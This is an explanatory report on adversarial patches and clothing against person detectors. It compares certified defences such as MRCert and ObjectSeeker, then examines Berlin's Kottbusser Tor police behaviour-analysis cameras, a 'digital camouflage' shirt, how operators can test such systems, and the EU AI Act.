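The program first checks whether any pair of masks changes the label. If none does, it returns the label, and it issues a certificate if no set of three masks changes it either. If a pair does change the label, the program looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the result, which suggests that this mask has covered the patch. It returns the label under that mask, and certifies it if no three further masks change it. If no set of four masks changes the label of a clean picture, the program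 will return the correct label, with a certificate, for that picture and for every version of it with one patch.

The table compares three ViT-based methods on clean ImageNet pictures: MRCert, PatchCURE (a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser) and the voting part of a defence called CrossCert.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Both directions, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Both directions, 32-pixel patch |
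|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert, voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | impossible | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou, Wei and colleagues also attacked 500 pictures with actual 16-pixel patches. The undefended ViT labelled 14.6% of them correctly, MRCert 62.4% and PatchCURE 67.6%. Among the pictures that the undefended model got wrong, MRCert returned a correct and certified label for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's accuracy fell to 49.0% and PatchCURE's to 62.2%. An operator who chooses MRCert therefore gets fewer correct labels but knows which ones are guaranteed.

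The certificate shows only that a patch has not changed the label, which can still be wrong if the model would have misclassified the clean picture too. It also assumes that the picture contains at most one patch of the expected size. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card. That is about 2.4 seconds per picture, during which a surveillance camera would record some 60 frames.

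### From labels to detections

A surveillance system needs to draw boxes around people, so a guarantee that covers only the label of a whole image is not enough. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first method to certify detectors against hiding attacks. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a convolutional network that only estimates where objects are. If this second network finds evidence of an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

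The proof relies on each output value of the second network depending on only a small area of the picture, 33 by 33 pixels. Neighbouring values are about eight pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 values in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 values for a picture. The network also sets all negative evidence to zero, so a patch can at most erase the evidence it touches. The proof holds for an object if enough evidence remains in its box for every allowed patch position.

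Xiang and Mittal count the defence as successful if it detects part of the object or raises an alert. That suits a system that sends alerts to a guard, but only if false alerts are rare. With the convolutional detector YOLOv4, false alerts occurred on 4.0% of unattacked pictures in PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 object classes. At that rate, video at 25 frames per second would produce one false alert per second on average, although the alerts would probably come in clusters.

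*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and hides each side of each line in turn. It then runs the detector on all 120 masked pictures. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masks hides the whole patch. The detector may then find the object from what is still visible, such as the legs of somebody with a patch on the chest. The masks do not depend on the patch's size, shape or position, so the operator does not have to know these in advance.

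The masked pictures produce many boxes for the same object. The program removes a box from a masked picture if a box from the unmasked picture covers more than 60% of it, and merges the remaining ones that overlap. An attacker who controls the unmasked picture could try to exploit this step by creating a false box that removes the good one. The proof shows that such a box would itself have to lie partly on the object. If g is the object's true box, b the good box from a masked picture and τ the 60% limit, the final result always contains a box that covers more than

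( τ·|b| − |b outside g| ) / |g|

of the object, where |·| stands for area. Suppose the object's box has 5,000 pixels and the good box 3,000, of which 600 lie outside the object. A false box must cover more than 1,800 pixels of the good box, and at most 600 of these can lie outside the object. More than 1,200 must therefore lie on it, or 24% of its area.

Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if this value is above zero, which means that a box with the right class covers some part of the object, however small. The box can also be any size, so a single box labelled "person" around the whole picture would count as detecting everybody in it. This guarantee is enough for raising an alarm when anybody enters a closed yard, but not for counting people or following one of them.

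### How many objects the proofs cover

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on YOLOR, a fast one-stage detector of the YOLO family, and on Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone. They set the confidence thresholds so that, without an attack, the detectors found 80% of objects in PASCAL VOC and 60% in COCO. The table shows the share of all objects certified against a square patch covering 1% of the picture. A patch counts as far away if it is more than a tenth of the picture's height and width from the object.

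| Pictures and position of patch | ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker, Swin backbone | DetectorGuard, YOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, far away | 58.9% | 68.0% | 32.7% |
| VOC, close | 46.7% | 55.2% | 25.1% |
| VOC, on the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
| COCO, far away | 41.5% | 34.9% | 13.7% |
| COCO, close | 28.8% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| COCO, on the object | 15.5% | 11.7% | 3.0% |

The comparison slightly understates ObjectSeeker's lead, because DetectorGuard does not guarantee the object's class. ObjectSeeker certifies about two to four points more when it does not have to guarantee the class either. The Swin backbone did better than YOLOR on VOC and worse on COCO, so these tests give no general reason to prefer a ViT backbone for this defence.

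The proofs cover the fewest cases when the patch is on the object, as it is when a person wears or carries one. Even in the best of these results, ObjectSeeker certified only 22.5% of all objects, or a little over a quarter of those that the detector found without an attack. The proofs are far more useful against a sticker or poster elsewhere in the scene, where enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the picture hardly changed the certified share on VOC. The figures include all classes of objects, so the share for people alone may be higher or lower.

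It is much harder to certify a defence against two patches than against one. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC pictures, using combinations of two masks. They certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, but only 5.1% when the patches were on it. These figures are estimates, because there were so many possible pairs of positions that the researchers checked only one in 2,500.

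Running a detector on 120 masked copies of each frame takes a lot of hardware. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics cards and further optimisation cut the time to 40 milliseconds per VOC image, just enough for 25 frames per second. They also suggest checking only some frames, which would suit an alarm that detects people who stay in view for several seconds.

### A lower score with a proof

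Zheng and colleagues included both certified defences in their 2025 benchmark. Because the proofs assume a small number of patches, they ran a separate test with one, two or three patches made by the T-SEA attack. The table gives AP for people, with some of the empirical defences for comparison:

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 43.67 |
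| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | 70.63 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | 71.45 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 67.35 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 84.74 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 86.12 |

NutNet, the best empirical defence in the benchmark overall, beat ObjectSeeker by 18 points on YOLOv3. Part of this difference is probably because AP counts a box only if it overlaps the true box by at least half, whereas ObjectSeeker is designed to put some box on some part of the person. A box around somebody's legs would meet ObjectSeeker's goal but count as a miss under AP.

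NutNet's score of 87.42 was measured against T-SEA, which was computed without regard to the defence, so it applies to an attacker who does not expect NutNet. The benchmark's adaptive attacks weakened NutNet more than they weakened DIFFender, and nobody knows how far a better attack could lower its score. With ObjectSeeker, an object covered by the proof stays detected whatever pattern the attacker computes, as long as the pattern stays within the proof's limits. An operator who expects a patient attacker with a copy of the whole system may reasonably prefer a lower score backed by this guarantee.

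The 69.16 is also a result against one attack, and the proof does not guarantee it. The proof covers only the certified share of objects. For patches on the object, that share was between 12% and 23% in the designers' own tests, which used other pictures and detectors. For all other objects, ObjectSeeker is an empirical defence like the rest, and on this evidence it is weaker than NutNet or PAD.

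In principle, an operator could combine the two defences by placing NutNet in front of the detector inside ObjectSeeker, because ObjectSeeker's proof holds for any detector. The operator would have to recompute the certificates for this setup and run NutNet 120 times per frame. Zheng and colleagues did not test the combination.

### Where the proof stops for clothing

Adversarial clothing breaks the assumption of one small patch and can be too large for the voting certificate to work. The person classifier of Cools and colleagues used close crops, in which the patch covered at least 30% of the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a square patch of that size is 123 pixels wide and can touch 141 of the 19-column bands. The certificate would then require a margin of more than 282 votes, but there are only 224, so no picture can be certified, however good the classifier is. A patterned shirt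 in such a crop would usually be wider than 93 pixels, the limit beyond which the certificate stops working.

In a wide view, the wearer takes up fewer columns, so a guarantee is mathematically possible again. But the proof assumes the attacker controls every band that touches the clothes, and it relies on the other bands, which show the pavement and the wall behind. It can therefore guarantee that the picture shows a street, but not that there is a person in it.

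The same difficulty affects detectors, but it is easy to miss because patch size is usually stated as a percentage of the whole picture. In a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a 1% patch is a square 144 pixels wide. A person 400 pixels high and 150 wide fills 2.9% of the picture, so a shirt and trousers that cover most of that area exceed the 1% limit. In the AdvSerial trial, a person 30 metres from the camera was only about 57 pixels high. Clothes at that distance are far below the limit, but a permitted patch could cover the whole person, and no detector can find somebody who is completely hidden. Xiang and Mittal found that over 44% of the objects in COCO were smaller than the 32-pixel patch in their tests.

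ObjectSeeker could treat a whole outfit as one large patch, because its masks do not depend on patch size. To remove all of the pattern, a mask would have to hide everything below the neck, and the detector would have to find the person from the head alone. Thirty lines in 1,080 rows are 35 pixels apart, and the head of the person at 30 metres is about 7 pixels high, so a line would cross it in only about one case in five. Even then, very little of the head would be visible above the line, and a patterned hat, like the one that helped against an overhead camera, would cover that part too.

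Groups are also a problem, because two people in patterned clothes count as two patches, and a proof for one patch does not cover them even if both are small in the picture. The MRCert paper outlines an extension from two patches to N, counting both the patch already in the picture and the additional one the proof allows for. A clean picture would then be certified in both directions if its label survives every set of 2N masks. The present version has N = 2 and so uses four masks, which leaves only 15.6% of ImageNet pictures certified in this way at 32 pixels.

 

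### Light and video

The proofs cover an attack with light only if it changes no pixels outside one region of the image. How the pixels were changed does not matter, so a projected spot that meets this condition counts as a patch. Xiang and colleagues note that they did not model lighting or printing. They let the attacker choose any pixel values in the patch, which makes the guarantee stronger than is needed against a real patch.

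The voting guarantee quickly becomes impractical as the attacked region grows. The coloured triangle that Zhao and colleagues used against CLIP can be up to about 90 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. It can therefore touch 108 of the 224 bands, each 19 columns wide, and the margin would have to exceed 216 of 224 votes. All these proofs also assume that nothing changes outside the attacked region, but a real lamp brightens the surroundings of its spot, and a shadow or nightfall can change nearly every pixel.

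For video, the proofs apply to each frame separately. Lyu and colleagues list video as future work. If ObjectSeeker's proof covers a person in three consecutive frames, at least one box will lie on that person in each, and Deep SORT needs three detections to start a track. However, the box may cover the head in one frame and the legs in the next, so the tracker may not recognise them as the same person.

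An operator also cannot tell which frames have this protection. ObjectSeeker's certificate requires the person's true bounding box, which researchers have for labelled test images but operators don't have for live video. MRCert can certify an image as it arrives, but it certifies only the image's label.

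## Police object recognition at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin

Kottbusser Tor is a busy roundabout in Berlin with an underground station, shops, flats and a police station built over the street. Since 28 October 2026, software has searched live pictures from 30 police cameras there for movements that suggest a crime, according to *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), published by netzpolitik.org, a news site that campaigns for digital rights. Two months earlier, an artist posed at Kottbusser Tor in a shirt meant to hide people from this kind of software.

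### What the software looks for

The police cameras watch the public square. Berlin's transport operator, the BVG, runs a separate system, so evidence about one does not apply to the other. The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras* reported that the BVG had 80 AI cameras in 16 stations in July 2026, including Kottbusser Tor, and that they watched tunnels and tracks closed to the public.

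Siebert (2026) reports in *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt* that the police cameras hang at 15 points and are meant to recognise certain crimes and emergencies around the clock. Schwarzbeck (2026) explains in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* that the software lays a stick figure over each person, turns the pose and movement into vectors and compares these with its training data. It also analyses the whole picture for context. If the software rates a scene as sufficiently likely to be relevant to the police, a monitor switches on in the control room, and an officer decides whether to ignore the scene or send a patrol.

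In Mannheim, where police have used similar software since 2018, a list names 15 kinds of behaviour, including hitting, kicking, shoving and choking. It also includes dancing and hugging, because the software has to tell harmless contact from violence. Berlin has no such list, according to Schwarzbeck, so the public does not know exactly which movements raise an alert. In July, Schwarzbeck (2026) reported in *Verhaltensscanner am Kotti startet noch im Sommer* that the police had confirmed one trigger, a person lying on the ground.

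The police chose the software on 26 May from five bidders and at first kept the supplier secret. Reuter (2026), in *Berliner Verhaltensscanner sollen Privatfirmen mit Echtdaten füttern*, identifies it as Adesso SE, an IT company with links to the camera-software firm Staige. Adesso uses a Staige system at its own headquarters and says it detects movement patterns and alerts guards when preset rules are met. Mannheim and Hamburg use software from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, so their experience is only a rough guide to Berlin.

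Neither the police nor Adesso appears to have published the type of model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a convolutional network, a ViT or a mixture. The method of producing the stick figures matters at least as much. Some pose-estimation programs first draw a box around each person and then look for the joints inside it, so a shirt that prevents the box also prevents the stick figure. Others search the whole picture for joints and then connect them into bodies, so they might still find the wearer's head, wrists and ankles.

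### The police's reasons and the critics' reasons

Berlin changed its police law in December 2025 to allow automated behaviour analysis in high-crime areas and around protected buildings. A 2026 report by the city's interior department (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport), *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025*, lists Kottbusser Tor and three other areas as pilot sites. It estimates that the equipment will cost about €2.47 million to buy and €2.13 million to run up to 2030.

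The police want to react faster and protect people better. Iris Spranger, the senator responsible for the interior, wants to send officers where they are needed, according to ntv's *Senatorin* (2026). Nobody can watch 30 pictures attentively for a whole shift, and somebody who collapses at night may get help sooner if the software detects the collapse. The interior department expects to need no more officers, though it may need nine more IT staff. The stick figures may also protect privacy to some extent. Schwarzbeck accepts that the software probably ignores faces, skin colour and tattoos.

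In an interview with Kurz (2026), *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“*, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objects that people are losing the chance to use public space anonymously. The cameras film everybody who crosses the square, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Schwarzbeck adds that each person moves in a unique way, so a stick figure may be less anonymous than it looks. He also expects officers to trust the software too readily (automation bias). At Kottbusser Tor, where knives and weapons are banned, the police can search people without specific grounds, so a mistaken alert can easily lead to a search.

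The alert for people on the ground could save the life of somebody who has overdosed, but it will also repeatedly flag the many homeless people who spend time on the square when they lie down. An evaluation would have to count both outcomes.

The law also lets the police use personal data to train and test AI systems. Reuter reports that private firms may receive recordings that have not been anonymised if anonymising them would defeat the purpose of the training. The Greens and the Left party have challenged the police law in Berlin's constitutional court, partly over this rule. Researchers at the Weizenbaum-Institut had already assessed the draft law against the constitutional standards of proportionality, clarity, purpose limits and transparency, and called for changes.

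In May 2025, Kamp's office (BlnBDI, 2025) reported that older cameras securing the police station at Kottbusser Tor filmed pedestrians and traffic without a sufficient legal basis. Those cameras were not part of the AI system, and the law has since changed.

Opinion in the neighbourhood is divided on the cameras, according to interviews with shopkeepers, social workers, a drug user and a privacy expert in *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Baack and Schwarzbeck, 2026).

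Nobody knows yet whether the system reduces violence. Vasili Franco, a Green member of the city parliament, argues that video surveillance at best moves crime elsewhere. His argument is about deterrence and does not address the police's claim that they can reach an incident sooner. The parties negotiating Berlin's next government have agreed to evaluate the surveillance in 2028. To settle the question, the evaluators would need response times and the number of incidents the software missed, as well as the number of alerts.

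### The "digital camouflage" shirt

The shirt is by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes Weckert's demonstration for the technology site 404 Media. Weckert stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, and the software drew a green box around him with the label "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held up the shirt, which has blurry green and pink shapes, and came back when he took it away. He could repeat the effect.

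In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says he trained the pattern with the open-source program behind AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that Hu and colleagues published in 2022. He says he tested it against YOLO-family detectors but does not name the version. The box vanished completely in Koebler's demonstration, so that result, unlike some of AdvTexture's published scores, does not depend on a strict rule for how well a box must fit.

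However, Koebler held the shirt up in front of his body, which kept the pattern flat and facing the camera. This favoured the shirt, because a worn garment folds and is often seen from the side. Any cloth held up like this also hides much of the body, so the demonstration needs a control with an equally bold ordinary shirt.

The demonstration provides no evidence about the police system, and Weckert does not claim that it does. He writes that his work "makes no claim about any specific government system" and that results depend on the model, distance, angle and light. An earlier listing by the art festival Ars Electronica, titled *Digital Camouflage*, advertised "a textile that makes you invisible to AI", a much stronger claim than he makes now.

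The dates alone rule out a test of Weckert's shirt against the running system. The newspaper taz published a photograph of him wearing it outside the station on 23 August, the day the police began installing cameras according to Schwarzbeck (2026), *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung*. Koebler's article appeared on 1 September. The caption in Fleckenstein (2026), *KI-Videoüberwachung in Berlin*, calls the AI "outwitted", but the police did not begin test runs on the square until 6 October.

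Published tests of AdvTexture suggest that a shirt like this could work much less well on the square than in the demonstration. A worn AdvTexture T-shirt lost most of its effect by 7 metres, and a pattern made on YOLOv2 hardly affected newer YOLO models. Weckert may have used a newer model, which would help against newer detectors, but Adesso's software may not use YOLO at all. The police cameras also look down from building walls.

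Even if the shirt suppressed the wearer's box, it might not prevent an alert. Violence involves at least two people, so if somebody in the shirt pushes over a person in ordinary clothes, the software can still detect a person lying on the ground. It also analyses the whole picture, not only the boxes. The shirt could also put the wearer at risk, because the software might not detect that they have collapsed. Nobody has published a test of any of these situations.

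### Patterns for sale

Weckert sells his shirt, and others have entered the market. Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, designs patterns for clothing and car wraps that "can hinder some surveillance algorithms", according to Tsui (2026) in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. Flock's cameras read number plates and are widespread in the United States. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign for adversarial clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August 2026, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, which indicates demand but not how well the clothes work.

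In the podcast, Swearingen discusses why detecting a person and recognising a face are different problems, which buyers can easily confuse. A detector has to find any human body in the picture, and a pattern on the torso covers much of what it relies on. A face-recognition system compares one face with stored faces, and a shirt leaves the face visible. Similarly, a wrap might stop a detector from reporting a car, but software that looks for the number plate separately can still read it.

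Wearing a rare pattern could backfire. Re-identification relies on appearance, and few people wear green and pink blotches. If the detector finds the wearer just once on each of two cameras, the shirt may make the two sightings easier to connect. This is plausible but untested for these garments.

### Transformers in products

Transformers are available in commercial surveillance software, though makers' catalogues do not list how many cameras run them. The chip maker NVIDIA offers PeopleNet Transformer, a pretrained detector for people, bags and faces. NVIDIA describes it as Deformable DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, so under the definitions used here it is a transformer detector on a convolutional backbone, not a ViT.

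Several research groups have attacked this design. NVIDIA trained its model on other data, so its weak points may differ, but an attacker can also obtain the trained model and compute an adversarial pattern directly against it.

NVIDIA offers a re-identification model, ReIdentificationNet Transformer, that uses Swin, a ViT with windowed attention. An installation could therefore find people with a partly convolutional detector and follow them with a ViT, in which case a hiding attack would target the detector rather than the ViT.

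### Attacks and errors in commercial systems

Independent attack tests on commercial person detection are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference, tested published traffic-sign attacks against the sign-recognition systems of production cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but this success mostly did not carry over to other systems, and overall success rates were much lower than the academic papers had suggested.

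One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign once they detect it and keep displaying it until the car has driven past, even if they don't detect it in later frames. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work almost without interruption along the whole approach, because a single detection can undo it. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only briefly, because the system stores that sign too.

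A surveillance system with a tracker has a similar memory, and tests of AdvSerial on trackers, though only simulated, also showed large differences between systems. The comparison is limited because a sign is flat and stationary, while a person bends, turns and walks. The study therefore suggests that a shirt that works on a demonstration camera may well fail on the Berlin police system, but may also work perfectly. Finding out would require a test on that system.

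Ordinary errors may be a bigger problem for operators than attacks. For the 2024 Olympic Games in Paris, France temporarily allowed software to search video for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, people who had fallen, crowd movements and entry into closed areas. The law did not allow face recognition. An evaluation committee led by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux reported in early 2025 that performance varied widely with the operator, the type of event and the position of the cameras. The software did fairly well at detecting people in closed areas or moving in the wrong direction, but was less reliable with abandoned objects and dense crowds.

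Detecting that somebody has crossed a line is easier than detecting an abandoned bag, because it depends on the person's position, which a detector supplies directly. Whether a bag is abandoned depends on who put it down and whether they are coming back. Telling a shove from a hug is closer to the bag problem, so good results in closed yards are not a reason to expect the same at Kottbusser Tor.

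Even rare errors add up across many cameras. Thirty cameras running day and night produce 720 camera-hours of video a day. If each camera raised one false alert every ten hours, the control room would get 72 a day, or one every 20 minutes. An operator could reduce that number by raising the alert threshold, but the software would then miss more real incidents, and an adversarial pattern could prevent an alert with a smaller drop in the software's confidence.

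### What an operator can do

An operator has access to the system that an outside attacker lacks, so it can have patterns computed on its own model and try them in front of its own cameras. A test with shirts bought online may give false reassurance. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, clothes with patterns computed on the public version of a model hid few wearers from an adversarially trained detector, while clothes with patterns computed on that detector hid most of them. If the system includes a defence, the operator should also account for it when having the pattern computed.

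Berlin's secrecy has some security value, but the city could still allow outside testing. A purchase contract could give independent testers access to the model under a duty of confidentiality and let them publish their results without the adversarial pattern. This would also benefit the city parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. According to its record, a member complained in a committee hearing that the public had learned about the plans from tenders and had received no comprehensive information.

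A test of a system like Berlin's should include staged falls and scuffles as well as the usual controls in plain clothes and a random print, because a missing detection box matters only if it prevents an alert. The testers should count whole walks or incidents instead of frames. If the system raises an alert in all of 60 independent staged falls, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Sixty falls by one person on one afternoon would be weaker evidence because they would not be independent.

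Ordinary blind spots deserve attention first because anyone can use them without special clothing. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* uses footage from three streets, including Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, to map where five detectors, most of them convolutional, were least confident. A program chose a path through these weak areas. Compared with direct or random paths, this path lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence by up to 0.13 and its highest confidence along the route by up to 0.09.

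The study's countermeasure replaces the single threshold with one that varies across the picture, so a person in a weak area needs a lower score to count as detected. This removed the reduction in the highest confidence, cut the reduction in the average to 0.08, and raised the share of people that a Faster R-CNN detector found by 3 percentage points. The gain is small, but the operator does not have to retrain the detector. A lower threshold can also cause more false alerts in the weak areas, so the operator has to measure both detections and false alerts there. An adversarial pattern that pushes the score close to zero would still prevent detection.

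Additional cameras help if they capture different information. Thirty cameras at 15 points average two per point, and two cameras on the same pole view the front of a shirt from almost the same angle. A camera across the square captures the side or back. AdvTexture was weaker from the side, but newer clothing works from most directions. In the multi-camera tests by Alam and colleagues, extra cameras helped only while few of them captured the patches, but clothing is visible to every camera with a clear view. A thermal camera provides different evidence, although researchers have made clothes that fool visible-light and thermal cameras at once.

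In Berlin, an officer sees a scene only after the software raises an alert, so human review can correct false alerts but not misses. If the software misses a scuffle, no monitor switches on. To find misses, someone has to watch a random sample of video without alerts. One percent of the 720 daily camera-hours is about seven hours, roughly one working shift. This check can reveal attacks with adversarial clothing, which detectors handle badly, because a human can easily see a person in a loud shirt. It also reduces privacy, because an officer would be watching people whom the software had not flagged. An operator could limit the checks to a few weeks a year or to staged incidents.

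The absence of an alert also does not prove that nothing happened. Suppose somebody enters a closed yard on one night in ten, and the system detects 95% of intruders and never raises a false alarm. After a night without an alert, the chance that somebody was there is only about 0.6%. If intruders wear clothes that make the system miss 75% of them, that chance rises to 7.7%, close to the 10% an operator would assume without the system. The operator's screen looks the same in both cases. A lock, a door contact or a patrol would provide evidence that does not depend on the same detector.

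On the day after the opening ceremony, Schwarzbeck watched a man shove a woman on the square, and no officers intervened. An outside observer could not tell why. The cameras may not have covered the spot, the light may have been too poor, or the software or the officer may have judged the scene harmless. The control room could distinguish these explanations only by keeping records of what the software detected, including scores too low for an alert.

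### The EU AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifetime. Makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks using a patch or a shirt and does not prescribe a test.

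The duty in Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for particular faces, and listed police uses, such as assessing a person's risk of committing an offence. Software that reports a shove without identifying anybody is not clearly on the list, so whether Article 15 covers the Berlin system may depend on how the authorities define its purpose. The case for high-risk status would be much stronger if the police began to recognise individuals by how they move.

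Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. Operators should check the date in the current consolidated text rather than in older guides. Berlin can require the same tests sooner through its contracts.

The 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning* from the US standards institute NIST provides terms that such contracts could use. It classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. Weckert's shirt is an evasion attack, because it changes the input to a model that has already been trained. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. They matter in Berlin because the law allows the police to use recordings for further training, and people in adversarial clothing could appear in those recordings.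 With correct labels, such pictures might make the software more robust. If the software generates the labels itself and nobody checks them, it could learn to classify the wearers as background.
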